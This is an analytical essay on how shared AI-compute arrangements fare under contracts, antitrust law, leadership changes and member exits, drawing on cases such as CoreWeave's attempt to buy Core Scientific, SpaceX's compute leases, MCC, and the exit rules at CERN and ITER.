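CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to other companies, signed twelve-year contracts in 2024 for space in data centres belonging to Core Scientific, a bitcoin miner that had just emerged from bankruptcy. Core Scientific owned the buildings and controlled the power supply, while CoreWeave owned the chips and paid for much of the work of converting the buildings.

CoreWeave tried to solve this by buying its landlord, Core Scientific, which had refused an offer of about $1 billion in June 2024. In July 2025 Core Scientific's board accepted an offer of about $9 billion in CoreWeave shares. CoreWeave expected the purchase to save it more than $10 billion in future rent. The agreement fixed the exchange at 0.1235 CoreWeave shares for each Core Scientific share, with no adjustment for price changes. CoreWeave's shares then fell, and Core Scientific's shareholders rejected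 the offer on 30 October, when it was worth less than the market price of their own shares.

Core Scientific's shareholders could reject the merger with CoreWeave at little risk, because CoreWeave had to keep paying rent for about a decade either way. The same contracts protected CoreWeave, which could hardly move its chips, by keeping the rent fixed after the vote. A long fixed-price contract gives both sides much of the protection that joint ownership is supposed to provide.

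Core Scientific had an earlier dispute with another customer, Celsius, a cryptocurrency lender that kept about 37,000 mining machines in its data centres. When electricity prices rose in 2022, Core Scientific passed on the increase and Celsius disputed the bills. Celsius went bankrupt that July, and US bankruptcy law stops a supplier from cutting off a bankrupt customer without the court's permission, so Core Scientific had to keep powering the machines at a loss. In December it filed for bankruptcy itself and named Celsius's unpaid bills as one of the causes. It switched the machines off in January 2023, and later that year Celsius bought a Texas site from it for $45 million in a deal that also settled the claims. The disputed clause covered who pays when power becomes more expensive, which is also likely to be the first thing a host and its partners argue about.

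A customer whose chips have not yet arrived is in a much stronger position. Crusoe, which developed the Abilene site, paused a large data centre in Wyoming in 2026. Collins (2026) reports in *Crusoe claimed it "paused" a plan to build a Wyoming data center* that Crusoe had failed to win customers, including Google, and that Google had pressed it to pause. Google owned nothing at the site, so Crusoe bore the cost of the pause.

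In October, Microsoft ended an agreement to rent computing from Nscale, a British start-up, because the planned data centre in Loughton, near London, could not get enough power in time. Nscale had intended to have 23,040 Nvidia chips running there by the first quarter of 2027, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk*. Grid officials then told the company that they could not supply enough power until the 2030s. Microsoft confirmed its exit, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026). Nscale says that its other contracts with Microsoft are unaffected and that it is looking for other sources of power. It had confidentially filed to sell shares in New York a month before Microsoft left.

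If Microsoft had owned half of the Loughton site, it would now be part-owner of a building without enough electricity. Governments that buy computing time in an EU gigafactory have chosen a similar position to Microsoft's, since they pay nothing until the machine passes a technical audit. The private partners bear the risk of a late grid connection and will presumably charge more to cover it.

### Renting from a rival

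In 2026, two AI developers began renting large amounts of computing from a competitor, SpaceX, which merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI that year. SpaceX trains its Grok models at its Colossus data centres in Memphis, and it had capacity to spare partly because of technical trouble. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into communication delays and mismatched chips when it connected Colossus 1 to its other data centres.

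Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice, according to the share prospectus that SpaceX published in May (quoted in Willison, 2026). The final prospectus in June added that neither party could give notice during the first three months. Musk called the arrangement a 180-day lease. In a post quoted in Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*, he said SpaceX had asked for the short term because "we might need the compute back at some point".

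Google agreed in June to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 chips. Its contract has a delivery condition that Anthropic's published terms lack. According to the filing that PYMNTS quotes, if SpaceX failed to supply the chips by 30 September and didn't make up the shortfall within another month, Google could end the contract immediately or keep the chips it had at a proportionally lower fee. Otherwise, either side can end the contract by giving 90 days' notice after 31 December.

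Anthropic and SpaceX have since enlarged their deal. Anthropic's October prospectus puts it at up to $120.5 billion in total, and about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a commentary that compares the two companies' filings. Neither side can cancel before January 2027 under one agreement or March 2027 under the other, and the 90 days start after that.

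| Contract | Full monthly fee | Total if it runs to the end | Earliest end | Most the customer must pay before then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June terms | $1.25bn | about $45bn | early November 2026 | $7.5bn |
| Google | $0.92bn | about $30bn | end of March 2027 | $5.5bn |
| Anthropic, October terms | $3.1bn | up to $120.5bn | early April and end of May 2027 | about $25bn, counting from October |

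The last column assumes the full fee for every month, so it somewhat overstates the real commitments. Even with that overstatement, the firm part of each contract is only about a fifth of the headline figure.

Either company can end the contract on 90 days' notice. In June SpaceX told the US securities regulator that it could easily give the capacity to other customers, because computing for advanced AI was scarce. The same scarcity makes it hard for Anthropic to find a replacement. Once all the capacity is delivered, Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as it spent on all its computing in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic has contracts with other suppliers, but much of their capacity will not arrive soon. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, counts $213.8 billion of commitments that are conditional or can be terminated, and Anthropic expects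 to spend only $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027.

A sudden break would also hurt SpaceX. It told the regulator that its business did not substantially depend on the Anthropic agreements, partly because of the 90-day exit. But by the third quarter, one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of its revenue. If that customer left, SpaceX would lose about a third of its revenue until it found new tenants, which might take weeks in a compute shortage or years in a glut.

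A short notice period is useful to Anthropic too. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic had committed at least $475 billion to future cloud purchases, much of it payable however little it uses. Many of its own customers, meanwhile, can leave with little or no notice. If demand fell, the SpaceX contracts would be among the few large costs that Anthropic could drop within months. This is probably why both companies kept the 90-day clause when they rewrote the rest.

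IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) describes Musk's public attacks on Anthropic's chatbot. The two companies can still do business because neither has to trust the other for more than a few months at a time. Co-owners of a machine with a five-year life have to trust each other for much longer. A 90-day exit would suit them badly because a replacement site takes 18 months or more to build, so a member could be without a machine for more than a year.

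### Antitrust limits on shared capacity

In both the United States and the EU, competitors may own or rent a data centre together, but they may not use it to agree on how much each produces or charges. American courts condemn such agreements almost automatically. They judge a genuine joint venture more leniently, weighing its benefits against the harm to competition. EU law is broadly similar, and exempts many joint production agreements if the partners' combined market share is 20% or less.

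Setting up a joint company doesn't exempt its owners from antitrust law. In *American Needle* (2010), the US Supreme Court considered a company through which National Football League teams jointly licensed their logos. The court held that the teams were still separate competitors when they made decisions through the company, so antitrust law applied to those decisions. The same would be true of a board of several AI developers when it set prices or rationed computing time.

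Joint owners can also have duties to outsiders that a single owner would not have. In 1912 the US Supreme Court ordered a group of railways that controlled the terminals and bridges at St Louis to admit competing railways on reasonable terms. Courts have been much more reluctant to make one company share what it built alone, and in *Trinko* (2004) the Supreme Court stressed that this duty is rare. SpaceX could therefore probably end a rival's lease under its notice clause without breaking antitrust law. If the three largest AI developers jointly owned the only suitable site and shut out a fourth, a court would examine the exclusion much more closely.

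Some safeguards that help governments share a machine are dangerous for competing companies. If every member receives the complete usage log to guard against a dishonest operator, OpenAI can see when Google starts a large training run and how long it lasts. An independent auditor can instead hold the full log and show each company only its own use and the totals. Requiring three members' signatures for any run on more than half of the chips is worse, because competitors would be approving each other's output.

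In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. The plaintiffs have a difficult case if public statements are most of their evidence. Under the Supreme Court's 2007 *Twombly* decision, similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough without facts that suggest an actual agreement, and American law generally protects companies that ask the government for regulation together. Anthropic and Google both rent from SpaceX, which gives the companies a reason to talk, but the rentals let the tenants produce more AI rather than less.

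A private consortium that capped its members' training runs would give antitrust plaintiffs a written agreement, which public statements do not provide. Its members might argue that the cap made AI safer, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978, when engineers claimed that a ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. Companies that want such a cap would face much less legal risk if a law or a regulator imposed it.

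### What the company cases leave out about states

Only the German group and Stargate each planned a large, jointly owned AI site, and neither plan produced a working machine with several owners. The other cases concern leases and supply contracts, so they offer little evidence of how co-owners vote once a machine is running. Nearly all of them also date from a few years of severe shortage, when anyone with electricity and chips could find another customer.

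States differ most from companies in how they settle disputes. Core Scientific and Celsius could not agree on a power bill, but a bankruptcy judge had authority over both, and each had assets that a creditor could claim. If Japan and Canada shared a machine in Japan and disagreed about electricity, no court would automatically have power over both governments. They could agree in advance to accept a tribunal's decisions, but Canada would struggle to enforce one in Japan. EU members are an exception because the Court of Justice can rule against them and impose fines, so a consortium made up only of EU members would resemble a commercial partnership more closely than one that included Japan or Canada would.

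Money also settles fewer disputes between states than between companies. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal as part of a deal worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and Celsius accepted a building as part of its settlement. A government that believes a partner is using the machine to develop weapons may refuse any sum. Its ministers may also let an expensive machine sit idle for a year if the dispute is popular at home, whereas a company's lenders would normally step in much sooner.

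However, states would probably find it harder to separate than these companies did. The five German companies separated after three weeks and lost almost nothing. Governments that share a machine usually also share trade agreements, and often a military alliance, so a member that left would risk those ties as well as its share of the chips. Germany and the United Kingdom both stayed in CERN after their 1994 quarrel over the cost of its collider.

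## What happens when leaders change

Governments that share a machine often have more to lose by leaving than companies do, but the ministers who sign the agreement rarely stay in office as long as the machine runs. Their successors had no part in writing the rules. Suppose each member has a one in four chance of getting a new head of government in any year. The chance that at least one member gets one in a given year is then 76% for a consortium of five and 96% for the eleven countries that share LUMI.

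### How trust is lost without a breach

Leadership changes when the consortium appoints a new director, when a member gets a new head (a minister, a government or a chief executive), or when someone buys a member, the host or the operator. Lawyers call this last case a change of control. The contract stays the same in all these cases, and trouble usually starts over matters it doesn't settle.

Suppose a director promises one member most of the machine in March if it gives up its January window. The contract only requires the operator's best efforts. The director leaves in February, and the successor, who has never heard of the swap, takes "best efforts" to mean providing whatever chips are free. The member gets a third of the machine. After that, neither it nor any member that hears the story will agree to a swap, so the schedule becomes more rigid for everyone.

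New ministers often inherit spending that a rival party approved. Suppose the agreement says that members "shall aim" to replace the chips after four years, and the old minister assured the others that her country would pay. Her successor reads "aim" literally and says so in an interview. The other members can't tell whether he is bargaining or leaving, so they plan a smaller upgrade and rent some capacity elsewhere. Seeing them plan without his country gives him a good reason not to pay, although nobody has broken the agreement.

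When a member is changing owners, the other members often hedge even earlier than when it changes leaders. For example, a cloud company that competes with the other members might seek to buy an engineering firm that owns a fifth of the machine. The contract gives machine time to the firm "and its affiliates", which used to mean two small subsidiaries but would include the cloud company after the sale. The other members might stop sharing technical details with the firm's engineers when the press reports the takeover talks, months before the sale closes.

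### Cooperation as a repeated game

Game theory can show how much of this risk a consortium can bear. In a simple model, two members decide every year whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 6. If both cheat, each gets 2. If only one cheats, for example by taking the other's machine-days, the cheater gets 10 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma because in a single year each member gets more by cheating, whatever the other does (10 instead of 6, or 2 instead of 0).

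Over many years, each member can threaten to stop cooperating for good if the other cheats. A cheater then gains 4 this year (10 instead of 6) and loses 4 in every later year (2 instead of 6). Let *d* be the weight a member gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. The year after next counts for *d*², and so on, so the total future loss is worth 4*d*/(1 − *d*) today. Cheating brings no net gain if that loss is at least 4, so cooperation needs *d* to be at least 0.5.

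Suppose that each year there is a probability *q* that a successor on the other side abandons the deal, after which both members get 2 a year. Cooperation then continues into the next year with probability 1 − *q*, so the weight on future cooperation falls from *d* to *d*(1 − *q*). If *d* = 0.9, cooperation holds while 0.9(1 − *q*) is at least 0.5, or *q* is at most about 0.44.

This limit assumes that there are only two members, that each can see what the other did, that the payoffs are the same every year, and that neither member's behaviour affects the risk. It also assumes no final year. If both know when the machine will close, each has reason to cheat at the end, and therefore just before the end, and so on back to the start. Other changes make the limit stricter:

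- If the successor leaves by cheating, so that the partner gets nothing for a year, the limit falls to 0.36.
- If members weigh next year at only 0.7, as a minister who expects to lose the next election might, it falls to 0.29.

Few governments come anywhere near a 44% yearly risk of dropping an agreement, so the limit looks generous. But the reward for cheating varies. In the year a new set of chips arrives, a host that seized them would gain far more than 10. A small risk of abandonment sharply reduces the size of the temptation that members can resist:

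| Yearly risk that a successor abandons the deal | Weight on next year's cooperation | Highest one-year payoff from cheating that a member will turn down |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 42 |
| 5% | 0.86 | 30 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 23 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 16 |
| 30% | 0.63 | 13 |
| 44% | 0.50 | 10 |

A 10% yearly risk of losing a partner is realistic. If a member has four partners, each with a one in four chance of getting a new leader in any year, and one new leader in ten withdraws from the consortium, the chance of losing at least one partner in a year is just under 10%. If one departure is enough to end the project, this risk cuts the largest temptation a member can resist almost in half.

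In the model, members' decisions depend on the risk they perceive. Even if a new minister fully intends to keep the agreement, partners who see a 50% chance that the minister will break it do better by cheating first.

### What studies of leaders and trust have found

Permanently punishing a whole country is a blunt threat, and governments often say their quarrel is only with its leader. In *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments* (2000), the political scientists Fiona McGillivray and Alastair Smith modelled a country that refuses to cooperate with a cheating leader but starts afresh with the successor. This gives citizens a reason to remove a leader who cheats, and gives a leader who wants to stay in office a reason not to cheat. With the payoffs used above, the weight on the future needed for cooperation becomes 4/(4 + *w*), where *w* is the yearly value of holding office.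 If *w* is 12, the required weight falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

This only works if both sides can remove their leaders without losing much. At a weight of 0.9, a country must lose less than 36 by replacing its leader, which is nine times the yearly loss from broken cooperation. Voters are unlikely to bring down a government over machine-days. But a cabinet can move a research minister much more easily, and a company can replace the executive who deals with the consortium. Members could therefore suspend a cheating partner's privileges until it sends a different representative.

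Forgiving all past cheating when a state replaces its minister would be too generous. A state whose minister cheats gets 10 that year instead of 6, then replaces the minister and returns to 6 the next year, so it comes out ahead if it loses less than 4 by replacing the minister. The new minister should have to repay the lost machine-days before the suspension ends.

McGillivray and Smith offered examples for their theory but no dataset. After the Gulf War, the Gulf states cut economic ties with Jordan because it refused to enforce sanctions on Iraq. When King Hussein died in February 1999, they quickly offered help to his son's government, although its policies hardly differed. Trade data also fit part of the theory. Trade between two countries tends to fall when an autocracy gets a new leader but changes little when a democracy does. Their later article, *The Impact of Leadership Turnover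 and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* (2005), allows for partners who can't see exactly how well the other side is cooperating. That is closer to the situation on a shared machine, where members may not know whether a maintenance stop is genuine.

A fresh start assumes that the successor wants the same things as the predecessor. In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) studied two-country military alliances between 1919 and 1989. They examined what happened when a new leader drew support from different domestic groups than the old one, and so might want different things. After such a change, non-democratic states were more likely to break an alliance in violation of its terms, but democracies were not.

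This is only partly reassuring for a consortium of democracies. A state that leaves an alliance by the agreed procedure has not violated it, but when a member leaves a compute consortium, proper notice does little to help a host left with a half-empty data hall. An alliance also costs little extra in a quiet year, whereas a consortium bills every member, which gives each new finance minister an occasion to reconsider. A new prime minister from the same party as the last is a smaller risk than one whose voters never wanted the machine. Leeds and Mattes (2022) make a similar argument about foreign policy in general in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*.

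Companies face the same problem when their contacts leave. Zaheer, McEvily and Perrone (1998) studied 107 pairs of buyers and suppliers in the electrical equipment industry and found that a manager's trust in a particular person at the other firm was related to, but distinct from, trust in the firm itself. Pairs with more trust in the firm tended to have easier negotiations, less conflict and better performance, while trust in the individual had little direct effect. They surveyed each pair only once, so they couldn't observe what happened when a trusted contact left, but their results suggest that a relationship can survive the loss if trust has already spread beyond two people. In a review of this research, Zaheer and Harris (2006) describe trust between organisations as something their members hold collectively, which takes contact between many of them.

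Losing trust wastes time even if nobody leaves. *The Economic Value of Trust in Supplier-Buyer Relationships* compares 453 relationships between carmakers and their suppliers in the United States, Japan and South Korea. The least trusted carmaker spent twice as large a share of its meeting time with suppliers on contracts and haggling as the most trusted one.

### MCC after Inman

Ten American computer and chip companies founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) in 1982 to pool their research in response to Japanese competition. Its first head was Bobby Ray Inman, a retired admiral and former deputy director of the CIA, who built it up in Austin, Texas. By September 1986 MCC had 21 members and 450 research staff, and Inman had announced that he would leave at the end of the year, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Moving US technology out of laboratories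 to the marketplace*. He said members had generally chosen to expand the research as new companies joined, rather than reduce their own part in it, which he took as a sign that they were satisfied.

In January 1987 Lockheed became the third member in a week to announce that it was leaving MCC, after Unisys and Allied-Signal, and MCC had not yet chosen Inman's successor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lockheed said it is leaving a high-tech consortium* (1987). Some of these members may have left because they didn't know who would run MCC next. But Unisys might have left whoever was in charge, because it was in the middle of a merger. It had been formed only the previous September, when Burroughs and Sperry merged. It was also selling large businesses, including Sperry's aerospace group for just over $1 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Honeywell Pays Unisys $1 Billion for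 Sperry Unit*.

The most important informal promise at MCC had lapsed while Inman was still there. The founders had meant to lend MCC their own researchers for several years, who would then bring the results back to their companies. Texas Monthly's *Is MCC Obsolete?* describes how members instead offered the staff they could spare. Inman rejected them and hired about 90% of his researchers from outside. These researchers did good work, but few people at the member companies knew them, and their reports went unread. Inman admitted that he had noticed this early. In the terms of the buyer-supplier study, the members trusted Inman, but their engineers had little contact with his researchers.

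His successor, Grant Dove of Texas Instruments, shortened the projects and opened them to non-members. Craig Fields, who had run the Pentagon's advanced research agency, took over in 1990 with a different view of MCC's purpose. The members had paid for research they could use, but much of it was sitting unused. Fields gave them the first chance to pay for turning a result into a product. If they declined, MCC could spin the project out as a separate company with outside money. Members soon felt that they were paying to start other people's businesses, and some of the researchers were more interested in those businesses than in the members' projects.

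MCC's board voted unanimously in September 1992 to create MCC Ventures, the subsidiary that backed such companies, but within two years it was holding special meetings about the subsidiary. MCC's yearly revenue had dropped from a peak of $70 million to about $40 million, and a small chip maker was suing MCC over technology that one of the subsidiary's partners had brought in. Fields resigned in March 1994, shortly before a jury awarded the chip maker more than $26 million.

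Werner (1994), who had been in charge of passing on the results of MCC's chip-design software research to members under all three heads, defended Fields in *He Built It, But They Didn't Come*. According to Werner, members started to question their returns in 1987 and 1988, with many feeling that they weren't even getting their money back, and support was already falling when Fields arrived. Werner thought Fields gave MCC time to rethink.

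Werner is probably right about the cause. The mainframe business that several founders depended on was collapsing, and companies laying off their own staff found it easier to cut MCC. Changes of leader did more limited harm, because each new head brought a new plan for a problem that had existed since MCC was founded. John McRary, who took over in June 1994, closed MCC Ventures and proposed returning to the founders' idea of borrowing researchers from the members. By then many of the original members had left or cut back, and MCC's board voted to dissolve it in 2000.

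### Microsoft and the dismissal of Sam Altman

By 2023 Microsoft depended on OpenAI much as a co-owner depends on its partner, although the two never jointly owned a supercomputer. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that investing in OpenAI had been a "one-way door". According to GeekWire's report of the testimony, Microsoft could not build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, so it diverted scarce computing from its own AI teams.

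Microsoft had protected its investment in OpenAI against some changes. GeekWire found in court documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the company's 2019 partnership agreement required the investors' approval for "Major Decisions", such as a merger, a dissolution or a change in the company's structure. Microsoft had contributed 85% of the investors' money and could therefore block any of these. But choosing the chief executive was not a Major Decision, and Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit board that made the choice.

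On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Mira Murati, the board's choice as interim head, called Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news. Nadella testified that he could not get clear reasons from the directors, and described the episode as "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

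Although OpenAI had not broken its agreement with Microsoft, by Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary for Altman and his colleagues, ready to register when the state office opened on Monday. Microsoft put the cost of hiring the team at roughly $25 billion. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella acknowledged in court that he had offered up to $29 billion. On Sunday night, Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire them, and nearly all of OpenAI's staff soon threatened to follow.

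Altman returned on Tuesday with a largely new board. Over those days Microsoft had gained a say in who would sit on it, which its contract had never given it. Nadella objected to two candidates, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Google and Amazon, and Altman kept asking him for his views. Nadella denies that he demanded Altman's return and says that the board could have ignored him about the candidates. The board did have that legal right, but Microsoft could have employed OpenAI's whole staff by the end of the week.

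That threat was credible because Microsoft owned the computers and had a licence to OpenAI's technology. A government that pays for a quarter of a machine in another country has no similar fallback, so it would be in a much weaker position if the host's new minister dismissed the operator over a weekend. The speed of the settlement is therefore a poor guide to how a consortium would fare.

Microsoft continued to hedge after Altman came back. It held a non-voting seat on OpenAI's board for some months, and in March 2024 it hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection, another AI company, to build its own consumer products. Part of this would have happened anyway, but Microsoft had received only ten minutes' notice of Altman's removal and had good reason to prepare for another sudden change.

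### The American withdrawals of January 2026

A new leader can take a state out of dozens of joint bodies at once. In February 2025, two weeks after returning to office, President Trump ordered a review of every international organisation the United States belonged to. On 7 January 2026 he directed the government to withdraw from 66 of them, 31 within the United Nations system and 35 outside it. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026), he judged that they no longer served American interests.

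*Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, lists predictable targets such as the UN's climate convention and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It also lists the International Lead and Zinc Study Group, the International Cotton Advisory Committee and the Forum of European National Highway Research Laboratories. A compute consortium therefore can't count on its technical work to keep it out of politics.

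For the eleven months between the review and the order, every organization that received American money had to plan for losing it. Trump eventually left many of them alone, but they still can't be sure of their funding because he said he was considering further findings. This is the hedging problem on a large scale, since one leader's review raised the perceived risk for all of these organizations at once.

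Trump also defined withdrawal from UN entities as no longer taking part or paying, as far as the law allows. Some of these entities, such as the Department of Economic and Social Affairs, are UN offices with no membership to give up. In a compute consortium that counts absences as votes against, as EuroHPC generally does, a member that stopped paying and attending but formally stayed could do more harm than one that left.

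The new US president dropped dozens of commitments, which seems to conflict with the evidence on alliances because the United States is a democracy. But most of these withdrawals end a membership without violating its terms. American presidents can usually withdraw without a vote in Congress, so the commitment is only as firm as the current president's support.

The United States' record with UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, gives a rough figure for the model. The country is leaving for the third time (NE Global, *U.S. plans to exit dozens of international organizations*, 2026). It rejoined in 2003, announced its next departure in 2017, rejoined in 2023 and announced another departure in 2025. Two announcements in sixteen years of membership come to about 12% a year. That is far above the average rate at which states leave international organisations, but well below the limit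 of 44%. Even so, a 12% rate cuts the largest temptation that a partner would resist from 42 to about 21.

ITER, the fusion reactor, is not among the 66, and much of what the United States spends on it goes to American companies that make the components. A single omission is weak evidence, but domestic suppliers give a new president a reason to stay. Despite its effects on ITER's schedule, contributing components instead of cash may be good protection against a change of leader.

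### What members can do in advance

Fixed terms for the director are the easiest remedy. Everyone knows when a change will come, so members needn't look for hidden reasons when a director leaves. CERN's Directors-General serve five-year terms, and in November 2024 its Council chose Mark Thomson to take over in January 2026, which gave him fourteen months to prepare. Staggering the terms of the director, the board's chair and the head of operations also keeps someone in office who remembers what the others promised. But a fixed term also protects a bad director. Members can allow early removal by a high majority, but in a small consortium the member that supplied the director may be able to block it.

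If the members appoint the director together, as CERN's do, none of them can treat the post as its own. Microsoft's experience suggests that a partner also needs to hear about a dismissal before it happens. An agreement could give each large member a few days' confidential notice and a chance to be heard, but no veto. Boards sometimes have to act within hours, for example if a director is copying a member's data, so the rule needs an exception for suspected misconduct, with the board giving its reasons within a week.

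Approval rights over a change of control work best against a sale of the facility itself. The gigafactories' public governance bodies, for example, must approve a new ultimate owner. These rights work badly if the consortium is a minor asset of the company being sold. Burroughs paid about $4.8 billion for Sperry, while founding membership of MCC had cost $500,000, so MCC could never have held up that merger by refusing consent. The other members would do better with an option to buy the departing company's share at a formula price, and a rule that restricts that company's access to technical information from the day it announces a sale.

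No government will let its partners approve the result of an election, but it can make its own withdrawal harder. Since 2023, US law has barred the president from leaving NATO without the consent of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. A parliament that approves money for a shared machine could require its own consent for withdrawal in the same way. This would constrain a minister more than it would a new parliamentary majority, and a determined government could still withhold the project's funding. Chips that enforce the agreed rules would constrain whoever is in office, but nobody sells them yet.

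A written handover takes little effort and deals directly with lapsed promises. The outgoing director or minister lists every informal commitment, and the successor accepts or rejects each one within, say, 90 days. In the March training run, the member would have learned in February that its swap was in doubt and could have asked for its window back. Rejecting a promise this early does less damage because nobody has yet relied on it under the new leader. Officials will leave some promises off the list, especially those that would embarrass them at home, and those are often the ones that matter most. A handover also doesn't settle differences of purpose. Fields worked beside Dove for eight months before becoming chief executive, and Dove stayed on as chairman, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Craig Fields has been promoted to president* (1991), but Fields still fell out with the members.

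### New leaders as repairers

All of these remedies treat a new leader as a risk, but a new leader can also help. The Gulf states reconciled with Jordan because it had a new king. MCC's board needed someone to end a subsidiary it had approved, and McRary did so soon after he arrived because he had no stake in defending it. A consortium that makes leaders very hard to replace will also keep the ones who caused the dispute.

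*A certain gamble* (2023) argues that only a change in a state's governing institutions should end its rivalry with another state, because a new leader's goodwill may leave with the leader. This challenges earlier research that linked changes of leader to the end of rivalries. By the paper's logic, consortium members have more reason to believe a new minister who accepts a binding rule, such as paying into a shared account in advance for the next upgrade, than one who makes a warm speech.

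ITER's members replaced its Director-General in 2015, two years after an outside assessment severely criticised the project's management and urged them to bring in a new head sooner than planned. They chose Bernard Bigot, a French official, and endorsed a plan that gave the Director-General more authority over their national agencies and a central reserve fund for design changes. Construction sped up under Bigot, who died in office in 2022, but the schedule kept slipping because the agencies still ordered the components.

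## How members leave and what they take with them

Some disputes continue through changes of minister and director until a member leaves. A member that leaves voluntarily, rather than being expelled, has to give notice, settle its debts, agree on the value of its share and retrieve its data. It may also keep some rights afterwards. The agreements behind EuroHPC, CERN and ITER cover notice in detail but barely address most of the other issues.

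### Notice and remaining debts

| | EuroHPC | CERN | ITER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest notice | Any time | Any time since 1961, except during a programme's minimum period | Any time since 2017, but never for the host |
| Delay before exit | Six months | Until the end of the next financial year | Until the end of the next financial year |
| What the leaver still owes | Whatever EuroHPC approved or incurred before the notice | No rule in the convention | Its share of construction, plus its share of decommissioning if it leaves during operation |
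| Payment for its share | None | None | None |
| Who settles a dispute | EU courts | The International Court of Justice, unless the states agree otherwise | A mediator, or an arbitrator if both sides agree |

Under the statutes that the European Union adopted in 2021, a member's exit from EuroHPC becomes "effective and irrevocable" six months after it notifies the executive director, so the member can presumably change its mind until then. It takes on no new debts after the day it gives notice, but no rule suspends its votes during the six months. A state that expects an expensive decision in June could therefore give notice in May and still vote on spending that only the other members would have to fund.

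CERN and ITER make members wait longer to leave. Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), a state that gives notice at any time in 2027 stays a member until the end of 2028. No state could give notice during the convention's first seven years, and Yugoslavia announced its exit in 1961, the year that ban ended. CERN's Council can also set a minimum period for taking part in a programme, but only if it also caps the programme's spending for that period. A similar rule would suit a compute consortium well, because members could commit to one generation of chips for five years at a capped cost without committing to the next.

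The ITER agreement, published on EUR-Lex, is the strictest of the three. A member that leaves before the reactor runs saves almost nothing, because it still owes its full contribution to construction. But if it refuses to pay, the other members can't take it to a court or tribunal without its consent.

Only the ITER agreement bars the host from leaving. A compute consortium needs a similar rule, since a host that leaves keeps the building, the grid connection and physical control of the chips. If the host's parliament would not accept a permanent ban, the agreement could require a departing host to keep the machine running for the others until the end of the chips' planned life.

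Long-term commitments such as pensions are easy to overlook. According to the CERN Staff Association's *Social protection of CERN employees and pensioners in case of withdrawal*, the laboratory's pension fund has liabilities of about 7 billion Swiss francs and its health insurance about 3 billion, and the member states' contributions have to cover both. A country that pays a tenth of the budget could be asked for about a billion francs when it leaves. But CERN's convention gives no formula for what a departing state owes, and if CERN closed with a deficit, only the remaining member states would have to cover it. The member states asked for a study of these risks in the 1970s, and CERN's management sent them a paper on a departing state's obligations in 2012.

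A compute consortium owes few pensions, but it may be committed to a ten-year electricity contract. A site that draws 50 megawatts all year at €80 per megawatt-hour pays about €35 million a year. If a member with a quarter share leaves with eight years to run, its share of the remaining bills is about €70 million. The consortium agreement should list contracts like this one, because a departing member will argue that it owes only for the power it used.

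### What a share is worth

None of the three agreements provides for paying a departing member for its share. EuroHPC and CERN can distribute a surplus only when they close, and only to those who are members at that point. A member that leaves a machine after two years therefore forfeits its share to those who stay. This discourages exit but gives the others a reason to pressure an unwanted partner to leave. Companies would rarely accept such terms, so a consortium that includes them needs a way to set a price for a departing member's share.

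**Book value** is the purchase price minus the depreciation recorded in the accounts. It is easy to calculate and hard to dispute. **Market value** is what a buyer would pay today, which depends on how scarce computing is. Suppose a consortium bought chips for €1 billion three years ago, writes them off evenly over five years, and could now sell them for €250 million. A member's 20% share is worth €80 million at book value and €50 million at market value.

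Debt makes the relative gap much wider. If the consortium borrowed €600 million of the price and has repaid three fifths of the loan, it still owes €240 million. The member's share is then worth €32 million at book value and €2 million at market value.

Market value can also exceed book value. In November 2025 CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, told investors that a customer had renewed a contract for more than 10,000 H100s at within 5% of the original price. Those chips had lost a good part of their book value by then. A departing member will ask for market value in a shortage and book value in a glut. Using the lower of the two protects the members who stay, and an average splits the risk. The agreement must also state whether a valuer may mark down a small share because it carries little control. An outsider would usually pay less than €50 million for 20% of a business worth €250 million.

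Some joint ventures between two companies avoid valuers. One partner names a price for half of the business, and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at that price. Lawyers sometimes call this a shotgun clause. If the partner naming the price thinks each half is worth €250 million, it can safely name that price, because it will either sell its half or buy the other for what it thinks a half is worth.

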